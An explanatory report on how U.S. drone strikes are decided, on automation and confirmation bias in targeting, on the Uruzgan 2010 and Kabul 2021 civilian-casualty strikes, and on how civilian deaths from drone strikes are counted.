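# Automation bias and sparse information in drone strike targeting: what the studies find

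## How is a drone strike decided, and what is automation bias?

A drone strike is an attack with a missile or bomb from an aircraft that carries no crew. Its operators may sit thousands of miles away, and most of what they know about the person on their screen comes from a camera, intercepted communications and older intelligence files. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. It matters here because armed forces have begun to give the people who decide on strikes software that sorts this information and proposes targets. Judging what such software changes requires knowing how the decision is made without it.

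### From nomination to release

The United States military flew the MQ-1 Predator for many years and now flies its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. A strike begins in one of two ways. In deliberate targeting, staff nominate a target, vet it and add it to a daily schedule of air missions. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this planning takes place 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up outside the day's plan. In Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force walk-through of a strike, an officer of the wing that flies these drones from Nevada said that most of the wing's strikes were dynamic.

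American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "find" step detects a possible target, "fix" establishes its exact location and identity, and "track" keeps a sensor on it. In the "target" step, staff check the legal and operational restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. "Engage" is the attack itself, and "assess" is a first look at the damage.

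The crew in the ground control station finds the target. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, points the camera and the targeting laser. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between them and the unit they support. Imagery analysts elsewhere watch the same live feed and tell the crew what they see. Clausen writes in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* that these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. This claim comes from the Air Force's own public affairs staff and is given without an error rate.

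Once the crew believes it has a valid target, it notifies a joint terminal attack controller, the service member who directs air attacks for a ground unit. The controller, who may be in an operations centre out of sight of the target, refers the strike to the ground force commander. A targeteer and a military lawyer advise the commander. The targeteer estimates the damage to people and buildings around the target, and the lawyer checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. If the commander is satisfied, he asks for approval from the first one-star general above him. The controller then sends the crew a standard nine-line attack briefing and clears it to fire. The pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the aim point until the missile lands. According to Thompson, the whole process takes from a few minutes to several hours.

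The controller can still call off the attack before the crew releases the missile. After release, he can order the sensor operator to move the laser, which guides the missile, to a spot where it will hurt nobody. The crew can also decline to carry out the attack. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and philosopher, interviewed Reaper crews for a chapter of McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen's *Remote Warfare* (2021). Several told him they had pushed back against a controller's instructions, and one pilot said that "the weapon is ultimately our responsibility".

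Many people have a say in the strike, but they don't each assess the target independently. The commander, the lawyer and the general depend heavily on one video feed and on how the crew and analysts interpret it. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, notes that a leader's certainty about a target's identity almost always rests on intelligence analysis. If that analysis is wrong, further approvals may do nothing to correct it.

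Who must approve a strike also depends on the place and the year. For strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, commanders needed the approval of seven decision makers, including the president. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and one dissent halted the operation. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened central control of such strikes. A defence official told Air Force Times for *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) that the new rules allow senior officers to strike officially designated terrorist targets without White House approval. The Central Intelligence Agency has also run its own drone strikes, but the Pentagon's manual on developing targets does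 not govern the agency's lethal operations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

### What the sensors leave out

Full-motion video, the live camera feed from a drone, is the crew's richest source of information, but it shows less than it seems to. The camera can zoom in enough to show what a man is carrying or zoom out to show the street around him, but it cannot do both at once. When two cars separate at a junction, a single camera can follow only one.

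The steep angle and flat picture hide much of what people use to recognise each other, such as faces and height. One of Chapa's pilots recalled a flight over Afghanistan in the MC-12, a surveillance plane with its crew on board, when analysts and ground staff watching the video feed reported two people burying a bomb in a culvert. The crew was uneasy and stalled the attack several times. Then the two walked up to a pair of adults, and everyone could see from the difference in size that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water through.

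Limited image resolution can lead to the same kind of error with objects. In *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, published in Articles of War, the legal scholar Shiri Krebs describes how Israeli forces in January 2009 mistook firewood held by five men in a drone image for rockets. The resulting attack on a house killed 21 civilians. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but they show heat and no colour. Investigators cited this as part of the reason the crew aboard an American gunship, again not a drone, did not recognise the red cross on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

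The feed also arrives late, because signals to and from a distant drone travel by satellite. The lag is long enough that a local crew with a direct radio link handles take-off and landing, when, as a sensor operator told MilitarySpot, "you do not want any delay". During a strike, a child may already have stepped out of a doorway that still looks empty on the screen. The video also has no sound, so nobody in the control station can hear whether the men in a courtyard are quarrelling, praying or bargaining.

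Intercepts fill some of these gaps, but a phone signal locates a handset without showing who is holding it. People lend phones, sell them, leave them in cars and swap their SIM cards. If an analyst has matched a number to a wanted man and traces its signal to a house, the analyst still has to assume that he is there with the phone.

Coverage also has gaps. Clouds, trees and roofs hide people from the camera, and crews change shift. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, if the sensor loses the target, the crew should repeat the "fix" step, which means identifying the target again. But Krebs argues that everyone focuses on the picture on the screen, which doesn't show what information is missing.

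### How certain, and of what

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as an identification drawn from observation and analysis of the target's characteristics, using methods that include visual recognition and electronic signals. They don't give a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Some rules have set the standard at "reasonable certainty" and others at "near certainty", and lawyers dispute which of the two the law of armed conflict requires. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that the standard is usually described as a threshold, at which the attacker is "certain enough". Allies also disagree about what to do in cases of doubt. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States rejects any legal presumption that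 a person or object is civilian. Two officers could therefore agree on what a video shows and still disagree about whether they may fire.

When analysts lack a face or a name, they often have to rely on behaviour. A pattern of life is the routine of a person or place as recorded by surveillance over time, such as who sleeps in the house, when the gate opens, and which cars come on Fridays. Analysts use it to locate a known person or to notice a departure from the routine. It can also be the only basis for a strike. A signature strike targets people for their behaviour when their names are not known. By contrast, the Obama administration's written policy for strikes on high-value terrorists required that the target's identity be known and that the attackers have near certainty he was present, according to We Are The Mighty's *These are the criteria for President Obama to order a drone strike*.

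Civilians die in drone strikes for two reasons. Attackers may mistake a civilian or civilian object for a military target, which is called misidentification, or they may identify the target correctly but harm people who are too close to it. The procedure has a dedicated tool for the second danger, the collateral damage estimate, which predicts the harm around the aim point from the weapon and the surroundings. The estimate assumes the target has been correctly identified. A strike on a lone driver on an empty road can therefore have an expected civilian toll of zero and still kill a civilian if the driver was misidentified, and using a smaller warhead would not prevent this.

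### Automation bias and its neighbours

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate two kinds of error caused by over-reliance on a machine. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to notice or act because the machine gave no alert. They also discuss harm from a bias against automation. A closely related bias, usually called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice although it is as good as or better than the alternative.

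An invented case shows how these differ. An informant reports that a grey pickup will bring rockets to a farm. At dusk a Reaper crew finds a grey pickup at the farm and two men unloading long, thin objects. The men are farmers unloading irrigation pipes. The command post has a decision-support system, software that sorts data and proposes or ranks options for a person to accept or reject.

Suppose the software labels the pickup a weapons transport. An analyst has pointed out that the objects bend when the men lift them, which rockets don't do. The commander approves the strike anyway because of the label. This is a commission error, and it is also automation bias because he set aside good contrary evidence.

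Or suppose the software compares the aim point with a list of protected sites and shows a warning if one is near. A clinic opened next door last month and nobody has added it to the list, so no warning appears. The lawyer has noticed people queuing with small children outside the building. Because the screen shows no warning, she does not ask about them, which is an omission error.

Suppose instead that the software is right. The pickup passed under trees for six minutes, and the software detects that a different vehicle came out. It has a better record at such comparisons than the analysts have, but the commander dismisses the result because he does not think a computer can tell one dusty truck from another. He orders the strike, and the farmers still die. Rejecting the software's result in this way is called algorithm aversion.

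Finally, consider the same case without software, where the commander believes the informant. The pickup drove slowly, so he concludes that the driver was being careful with explosives. Had it driven fast, he would have concluded that the driver was fleeing. He expects rockets, so he mistakes pipes for them. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. An Air Force investigation named it as a cause of the Kabul strike of August 2021.

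Automation bias involves relying on a conclusion that a machine has produced, such as a label, a match, a ranking, or the presence or absence of an alert. Misreading a video is not automation bias by itself, because the camera supplies only images, though Krebs has reason to warn that people trust those images too much. In practice, automation bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other. If the software's label comes first, everything afterwards seems to confirm it, and an investigator may find it hard to say which bias caused the error.

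Not every commission error shows bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the commander has nothing better to go on, he should follow it, and he will be wrong 5 times in 100. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, so judging it requires knowing the accuracy. That depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the people or objects examined. Suppose software scans 10,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters. It picks out 9 of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Of the roughly 109 names on the list, 9 are fighters, about one in twelve. An officer who hears "90 per cent detection, 1 per cent false alarms" may well trust each name far more than that.

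### Three ways to divide the decision

A person can decide from raw data, meaning video, intercepts, files and the spoken judgement of other people. The Air Force procedure above works this way. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019), in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, wrote that drones at the time had only limited autonomous functions, and an autopilot does not change who judges the target. Misreadings and confirmation bias can occur in this arrangement, but automation bias cannot, because there is no automated judgement to defer to.

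A person can instead decide whether to accept a proposal from software. That person might be an analyst who spends a week checking one name from a ranked list, or an officer who has twenty seconds to press "accept". Both errors of over-reliance can occur here, and so can algorithm aversion. How often they occur will depend on whether the person has the time, and some separate information, to find out that the proposal is wrong.

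Software can also make the decision itself, selecting a target and attacking it without a person approving that particular attack. The term "autonomous weapon" is of limited help in identifying these cases, because there is no agreement on what it means, as Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A more practical test is what happens if the person in the room does nothing. If nothing is fired, the software has made a proposal. If the weapon fires unless somebody intervenes in time, the software has decided, and the person holds a veto. If there is no veto, nobody is involved at the moment of attack who could trust the machine too much, so any over-reliance lies with the people who chose to field the system and set the conditions under which it may fire.

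## How did crews misread what they saw in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021?

Before two American strikes on civilians, one in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010 and one in Kabul in August 2021, people watched the victims for hours and mistook them for an enemy about to attack. The strikes left an unusually full record of how people make decisions from video, intercepts and each other's opinions. Much more is public about Uruzgan because the Los Angeles Times published the official transcript of the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The main public account of the Kabul strike is a briefing by the Air Force's inspector general on a classified report.

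### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, two SUVs and a pickup were carrying more than thirty people through western Uruzgan. According to Cockburn's *Kill Chain*, they came from the same cluster of mountain villages. Some of the men were going to Iran to look for work, others were shopkeepers or students, and the women were bringing turkeys to relatives in Kabul. Their route led towards the village of Khod, where a U.S. Special Forces team and Afghan soldiers had just landed for a raid. The Americans had overheard a radio call for Taliban fighters to gather and defend the village, so they were expecting Taliban reinforcements when the vehicles appeared. Such teams were small and lightly armed, so they often called for air strikes when they believed they were outnumbered, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020).

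The raid's ground force commander, a captain, had the authority to order a strike but could not see the vehicles. He depended on his joint terminal attack controller, a sergeant, who spoke by radio with a Predator pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In Florida, a team of video analysts called "screeners" watched the same feed under a civilian contractor. The contractor's central role surprised the Army's investigator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). The screeners could type messages to the crew's mission intelligence coordinator and to a command post in Kandahar, but they had no line to the controller, so the captain learned what they saw only if the pilot passed it on.

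*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations, follows the decision minute by minute, using the transcript and the interviews Major General Timothy McHale conducted for the Army investigation he led.

The first reports of weapons rested on very little evidence. At 5:11 a.m. the pilot asked whether one man was armed, and the sensor operator couldn't tell. A few minutes later the pilot thought he saw a rifle. The sensor operator suggested it might be a warm patch where somebody had been sitting, and the pilot replied, in extracts published by the anti-war writer David Swanson, "I was hoping we could make a rifle out". At 5:34 both men believed they saw one. The screeners reported a "possible weapon", and the pilot radioed a "possible rifle" to the controller. Two minutes later the log at the Kandahar command post recorded, from the captain's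 report, that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". Shortly after 6:30 two Kiowa helicopters took off to help, and their commander radioed that he was responding to trucks "with heavy weapons". Nobody watching the video had seen a heavy weapon, and an hour later the controller was still asking the crew to look for something like a mortar.

Reports of children became less certain as the crew passed them on. At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV, and at 5:38 they reported two. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted people had children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not to call a rifle. He then told the controller about "two possible children". The screeners' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, did not include the word "possible", though the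 sergeant maintained that all such calls had been tentative. At 5:41 the crew saw what looked like a scuffle beside the pickup, and the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the screeners.

Two hours later the pilot passed on the screeners' full count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve years old, and the screeners then revised their call to a single adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By Cockburn's account, the helicopter crews heard only that there were 21 men and at least three identified weapons, with no mention of children. Two of the boys who died were three and four years old.

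Later reports dropped the word "possible" when describing the weapons but kept it for the children, and eventually left out the children altogether. The screeners were closer to the truth than the crew, but their count was also badly wrong. They missed all six or seven women in the convoy, who looked just like the men in infrared, and they also reported weapons. If the pilot had relayed every message word for word, the captain would have had reason to doubt, but he still would not have known who was in the cars.

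Shortly before 7 a.m. two F-15E jets flew over the convoy, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The turn might have settled whether the convoy was a threat, but the controller thought the vehicles were either trying to flank his team or avoiding contact. In Florida the lead screener checked their route on a digital map and wrote that they seemed to be "evading the area". She then sent a second message saying they were too far from the Americans to be flanking. The intelligence coordinator dismissed it, and the pilot never passed it on. The pilot told McHale that treating the movement as a possible flanking manoeuvre was "the most conservative call", because it protected the soldiers on the ground. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean holding fire. Driving towards the team and driving west had both been treated as an attack. When investigators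 later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he replied, "Travelled north."

Officers at two command posts were watching the same video. In Kandahar, the night duty officer had been in the job for three weeks, and the three officers senior enough to guide him were asleep. His replacement came on at 7:35, saw the convoy moving away from Khod and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the straight-line distance, which was 12.8 kilometres. He advised that the grounds for a strike were insufficient because he could see no hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. The commander in Kandahar agreed instead to have Apache helicopters stop the vehicles and soldiers search them.

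Colonel Gus Benton watched the video at Bagram, the next headquarters up, and pressed Kandahar for a strike because he believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. He admitted under questioning that he had missed the icon on the feed that showed their direction of travel. According to one of McHale's officers, the convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw it and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired.

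The captain did not know about the plan to stop and search the vehicles. An officer in Kandahar assumed that the raiding party had switched off its satellite communications to save batteries. New intercepts had convinced the captain that fighters were closing in on him from two sides. He estimated that the convoy would arrive in fifteen to twenty minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours. The Kiowas fired at about 8:46.

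The survivors didn't run, which puzzled the crew in Nevada. When the safety observer asked whether some of them were wearing burqas, the pilot answered that "they were all PIDed [positively identified] as males". He still trusted the earlier identification over the picture in front of him. The helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, realised that women and children were there, and stopped shooting.

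U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. McHale found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or downplayed anything that suggested the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and allied forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. McHale also wanted to abolish the term "military-age male" because it implied that every adult man was a combatant, and McChrystal agreed. Cockburn reports that investigators also found "positive identification" meant entirely different things to different people that night.

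### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 170 other people at the city's airport. American troops were leaving the country and had no intelligence sources on the ground. A strike cell in Qatar, the team that tracks and attacks targets remotely, was following several suspected threats at once. Krebs writes in Articles of War that one warning concerned a white Toyota Corolla at a particular place near the airport. Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, drove a white Corolla. A drone tracked him for about eight hours.

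The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare* reports that the crew fired a Hellfire missile when Ahmadi reached his home, just as three children were rushing out to greet him. He and nine others died. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) published a list of the dead that includes seven children aged 2 to 16. The military at first defended the attack as a "righteous strike" that had prevented another bombing.

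Air Force Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike, told reporters how ordinary events had come to look suspicious. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two of his examples, a stop and a computer bag. The table below lists these and the other ambiguous sights from Kabul, along with those from Uruzgan not explained above.

| Strike | What the watchers saw | How they read it | Innocent explanation |
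|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Vehicles flash their lights at each other before driving on together | Fighters are signalling | Neighbours are travelling in a group at night |
| Uruzgan | Cold spots on the men's chests, but no visible weapons | The men are hiding weapons under their clothes | They are wearing loose traditional clothing; the captain later searched for a weapon and found none |
| Uruzgan | People seem to wrestle at the back of the pickup | Fighters are forcing human shields aboard | Passengers are probably climbing back in; screeners had just seen a man help a child into an SUV |
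| Uruzgan | About twenty people stop and pray | This is what the Taliban do | It is the dawn prayer |
| Kabul | A white Corolla | It is the car in the warning | Ahmadi owns one of the most common cars in the country |
| Kabul | The driver stops at a suspected Islamic State location | He is meeting the plotters | He is running errands for work |
| Kabul | Somebody hands over a computer bag | The airport bomber had used a computer bag | Aid workers carry computers |
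| Kabul | Men load containers into the car | They are preparing a bomb | The containers hold water |

Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said interviewed 29 people and found neither a violation of law nor criminal negligence. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), to the heightened threat. He also found evidence of children at the site in video from two minutes before the launch. According to The Washington Times (2021), he thought the analysts in Qatar could easily have missed it and considered their conclusions wrong but not unreasonable.

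Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias and better information sharing within the team during a strike. His most concrete suggestion was a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagined this person pointing out that the activity on screen could be nefarious but "could also be very benign".

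Events in Uruzgan suggest that a person who is allowed to object also needs direct access to whoever decides on the strike. The lead screener had challenged the crew's interpretation, and the lawyer in Kandahar had argued against a strike, but neither could speak to the captain. A red team placed beside the person who decides would solve that problem, provided that person listens. It would also take time, and Said stressed how little a strike cell has when it believes a bomber is on the way.

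### Why more video did not help

People watched the Uruzgan convoy for more than three hours and Ahmadi's car for about eight, but in a third case the surveillance was far longer. In January 2015 an American drone strike on a compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American aid contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. When President Barack Obama disclosed their deaths that April, he said that officials had relied on hundreds of hours of surveillance and had believed that no civilians were present. They had identified the compound correctly. But captors have good reason to keep hostages indoors, and more hours of overhead video would not have shown anyone who never left the building.

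In Uruzgan and Kabul, the camera recorded the relevant people, but most of what it showed could have been the behaviour of either civilians or fighters. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Afghan travellers are about as likely to pray at dawn as Afghan fighters, so seeing people pray then should leave a watcher about as suspicious as before.

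A watcher who treats neutral behaviour as suspicious can become almost certain that a car carries fighters without learning anything new. As an invented example, suppose the odds that it carries fighters are 1 to 50. The watcher then sees ten things, such as a prayer, a repair and a stop, that are equally likely whether or not the car carries fighters. The odds should still be 1 to 50. If he treats each one as twice as likely from fighters, he doubles the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024. He ends up at about 20 to 1 in favour of fighters, or 95 per cent certain. More video makes this error worse because it gives him more to misread.

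Missing evidence can also mislead crews. The Uruzgan crew saw no rifles and took this as a sign that the men had hidden them. A watcher who expects fighters to hide their weapons can grow more confident that a man is a fighter whether or not he sees a rifle. At 7:35 the pilot briefly considered the correct explanation, saying that the convoy might just be "the locals trying to get away", but added that he didn't think so.

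The long surveillance did help some of the people watching. The screeners had time to work out that the convoy was leaving the area, and the Kandahar lawyer had time to measure the distance. Both used a map to test the suspicion. The crew, whose account was the one that reached the captain, mostly looked for a rifle and for a road that led south.

Analysts can find details in a recording that they missed live. The Intercept published a redacted record of another military inquiry, into a strike that killed a woman and a child. Analysts had mistaken the woman for a man and disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle. They established how many adults had got in, and that a child was with them, only after the strike, when they could watch the tape repeatedly. The investigator named time as the biggest factor and recommended that senior analysts tell their teams before each shift that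 accuracy matters more than speed.

Live video can add to the pressure to act quickly. Commanders may act on it before they fully understand what they are seeing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. The Marine battalion in that case had recently revised its procedures to get Predator strikes faster. Extra analysts can catch errors, but they can also delay a strike that soldiers under fire need.

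### Do the images mislead, or do the crews?

In Articles of War, Krebs describes drone images as imperfect but so persuasive that they are hard to refute. Viewers fill in what is unclear, and she names two biases besides confirmation bias that affect how they do so. Availability bias leads people to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, so a figure in a district with known insurgents is more likely to look like an insurgent. Anchoring keeps people too close to their first estimate. Viewers then treat the result as something they saw, although they guessed part of it.

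The Uruzgan investigation only partly supports this. The crew did come to treat guesses as sightings, but the suspicion came from the radio intercepts, before anyone had a good look at the vehicles, and the lawyer who watched the same feed remained unconvinced. The images could be misread, and whether people misread them depended largely on what they already believed. Krebs accepts that drone video provides essential information and does not claim that armies would decide better without it.

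Krebs also objects to how investigators use the idea of bias. Said's finding both explained the Kabul deaths and helped to excuse them, since a biased but honest mistake broke no law. Krebs argues instead that if armed forces know people misread drone video in predictable ways, guarding against those errors may be part of their legal duty to take precautions. She proposes making disagreements about the video more visible to decision-makers and providing training on the technology's blind spots. She would also hold the organisation accountable more than the individual, so that people can report their own mistakes without fear.

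Holder (2022), in *Compliance trap*, uses Uruzgan to criticise the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable, however regrettable, whenever an attack complies with the law. Kabul fits his concern. Said found no violation, and the two senior commanders who reviewed his report made no recommendations on accountability, according to Hadley (2021), in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. McHale described much the same bias in the Uruzgan crew as Said found in Kabul, but the Uruzgan strike ended officers' careers or at least marred their records.

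Joseph Chapa, the Air Force officer who interviewed Reaper crews about refusing a controller's instructions, argues that crews exercise real judgment and often know more about the situation below than fast-jet pilots do. Even the Uruzgan record partly supports the comparison. The captain was furious when the F-15Es arrived because he thought their pilots could not identify people from such a height. Predator crews, by contrast, can stay for hours. One operator told Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer whose book The Intercept reviewed, that he had followed some targets for four or five days and knew where they lived and what they did.

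Watching a known person over days gives a crew valuable knowledge, but the crew in Uruzgan had never seen the vehicles before that night. The pilot had flown a thousand missions and trained other pilots, and he and the sensor operator had worked together for years. The pilot used his own judgment in deciding which of the screeners' messages to relay and how to word them, and much of the harm came from those decisions. Chapa's interviews show that a crew's discretion can stop a bad attack, and McHale's show that it can also contribute to one.

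There is little evidence on which of the two happens more often. Jevglevskaja and Galliott report that in the largest study of its kind, by Air Force Colonel Joseph Campo, none of the 111 crew members thought that flying a drone in combat was comparable to a video game. This is evidence against the caricature of crews as indifferent gamers, but a crew can take killing seriously and still misread a scene. Few operators have spoken in public, so Chapa himself has advised caution with their accounts.

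The investigations are also a small and unusual selection. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, many of the most powerful critiques of military drones draw on the single case of Uruzgan, where the drone did not fire. American commanders officially acknowledged the deaths in Uruzgan only after surgeons at a Dutch military hospital told their American colleagues about the wounded. The Pentagon dropped its first account of the Kabul strike after journalists disproved it. Investigators might never learn of a similar mistake in a place with no hospital and no reporters. There is also normally no inquiry when a crew reads equally ambiguous behaviour correctly or calls off an attack in time.

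Investigators also know the outcome of the strike, which Krebs notes can distort their judgment through outcome bias. A computer bag looks harmless once everyone knows who was carrying it. Had Ahmadi been a bomber, the same eight hours of video might now be cited as an example of patient intelligence work. The inquiries can establish how a misreading developed in a particular case, but estimating how often crews misread what they see requires casualty records from many strikes, including those that nobody investigated.

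## How often do strikes hit the wrong people?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often attackers mistake civilians for fighters, but narrower figures exist. According to press counts, either 9 or 20 per cent of American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013 killed civilians, depending on how the counter classifies the dead whose status is unknown. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm that analysts traced to American forces. People often quote these figures as if they measured the same thing.

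### Four measures of harm

In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, each aimed at one named man, the strikes kill 200 people: 60 of the named men, 110 other fighters and 30 civilians. The civilians die in 10 of the strikes. In five of those, the attackers mistake civilians for fighters, and in the other five they hit the right target but also kill civilians nearby.

The campaign killed an average of 0.3 civilians per strike, though a single bomb on a crowded house can change that average a great deal. Ten per cent of strikes harmed civilians, but this figure counts a strike that kills one civilian the same as a strike that kills thirty. Of the people killed, 70 per cent were not the intended target, although most of those 140 people were fighters. Misidentification accounted for half of the harmful strikes, but its share of the deaths could be much higher or lower, depending on how many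 people died in each strike.

None of these figures measures how often a strike hits people whom the attackers misidentified. In the invented campaign, 10 per cent of strikes harm civilians and 50 per cent of those began with a misidentification, so the rate is 5 strikes in 100. Real studies seldom measure both shares for the same strikes, and multiplying a figure from Pakistan by one from Afghanistan would not give the rate for either war.

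### Official and outside counts

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a federally funded American research organisation, has done much of the work on this subject. In *Rethinking the Drone War* (Marine Corps University Press, 2016), he and Diane Vavrichek compared two independent databases of drone strikes in Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a media organisation in London, built one from press reports, leaked documents, court filings and its own field investigations. New America, an American think tank, built the other from a list of news outlets it considered reputable.

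The Bureau sorted the dead into civilians and militants, and New America had a third category for people of unknown status. Lewis calculated New America's figures twice, the second time counting those of unknown status as civilians, because international humanitarian law treats a person as a civilian when there is doubt. He used the lowest estimate for each strike.

| Pakistan, 2004–13 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America, known civilians only | New America, civilians and unknown |
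|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 (20%) | 32 (9%) | 75 (20%) |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike that killed any | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

Reclassifying 198 unidentified dead people as civilians more than doubled the share of strikes counted as killing civilians. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*, a critique of an earlier version of this analysis, objected that soldiers may have to presume a stranger is a civilian when deciding whether to fire, but this is no reason to count every unidentified dead person as one in a statistical analysis. It added that using only the lowest estimates biases the figures in the opposite direction, and that the two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

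The Bureau's count and New America's adjusted count are both 75 harmful strikes. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both organisations relied heavily on news reports from a region that few journalists could enter. The Pakistani government reported at least 400 confirmed civilian deaths to a United Nations investigator, plus 200 deaths of people who were probably not combatants. It thought even these numbers were too low. The Bureau's highest estimate was 951.

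A ten-year average also obscures a large fall in the share of strikes that killed civilians. The share was about two-thirds before 2008, when there were few strikes, about a third in 2008 and 2009, and 13 or 14 per cent from 2010 onwards. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* put it at about 8 per cent for strikes since 2011, with a sharp drop in 2013. Just Security complained that the study gave too little weight to that drop, since the civilian toll for 2013 was close to zero. The counts can't show whether crews got better at identifying people or held fire more often when civilians were nearby.

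American officials gave much lower numbers. In June 2011 John Brennan, the White House counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" from American drone strikes in about a year. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* compared this claim with the Bureau's estimates of 84 to 193 civilian deaths in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011.

The government published its first overall count in July 2016. It estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Airstrikes Iraq and Syria Versus Drone Strikes Pakistan Yemen and Somalia* took the midpoint, 90 deaths, and calculated 0.19 civilian deaths per strike. Lewis's press-based figures for Pakistan from 2010 onwards come to about 0.5 per strike. The two cover different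 years and countries, so disagreement about the facts can explain only part of the gap. But CounterVortex reported that some human rights groups put the civilian toll as high as 1,000 for the period the government counted.

The counts differ partly because of terminology. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that the trackers define their terms differently and that "militant", the usual word in press reports, is not a legal category. A man who carries a rifle and sells food to insurgents but has never fought might appear as a militant in one count and a civilian in another.

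The military and intelligence agencies often can't send anyone to the place they have hit, according to Space Daily's *US reveals death tolls from drone and air strikes*. They then have to judge the result from the air, with the same kind of imagery they used to choose the target.

Misidentifications are hard to count because a crew that believes a man is a fighter will normally report his death as that of a fighter. The strike then goes into the record as a success unless somebody on the ground objects. In July 2008 American aircraft attacked a group walking to a wedding in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan. A military spokesman said that the missile had struck militants and denied that civilians had died. Local people found and identified the bodies, and an American inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties.

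After air strikes in Farah province in May 2009, a Marine Corps general said he believed the Taliban had killed the dead families with grenades and rifles. Nobody on the American side had inspected the compounds, because commanders thought it was too dangerous. A military investigation soon found that the strikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties.

A counting rule could have the same effect as these mistakes. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved otherwise. Just Security says the report's accuracy was never clear, and that the White House eventually denied it.

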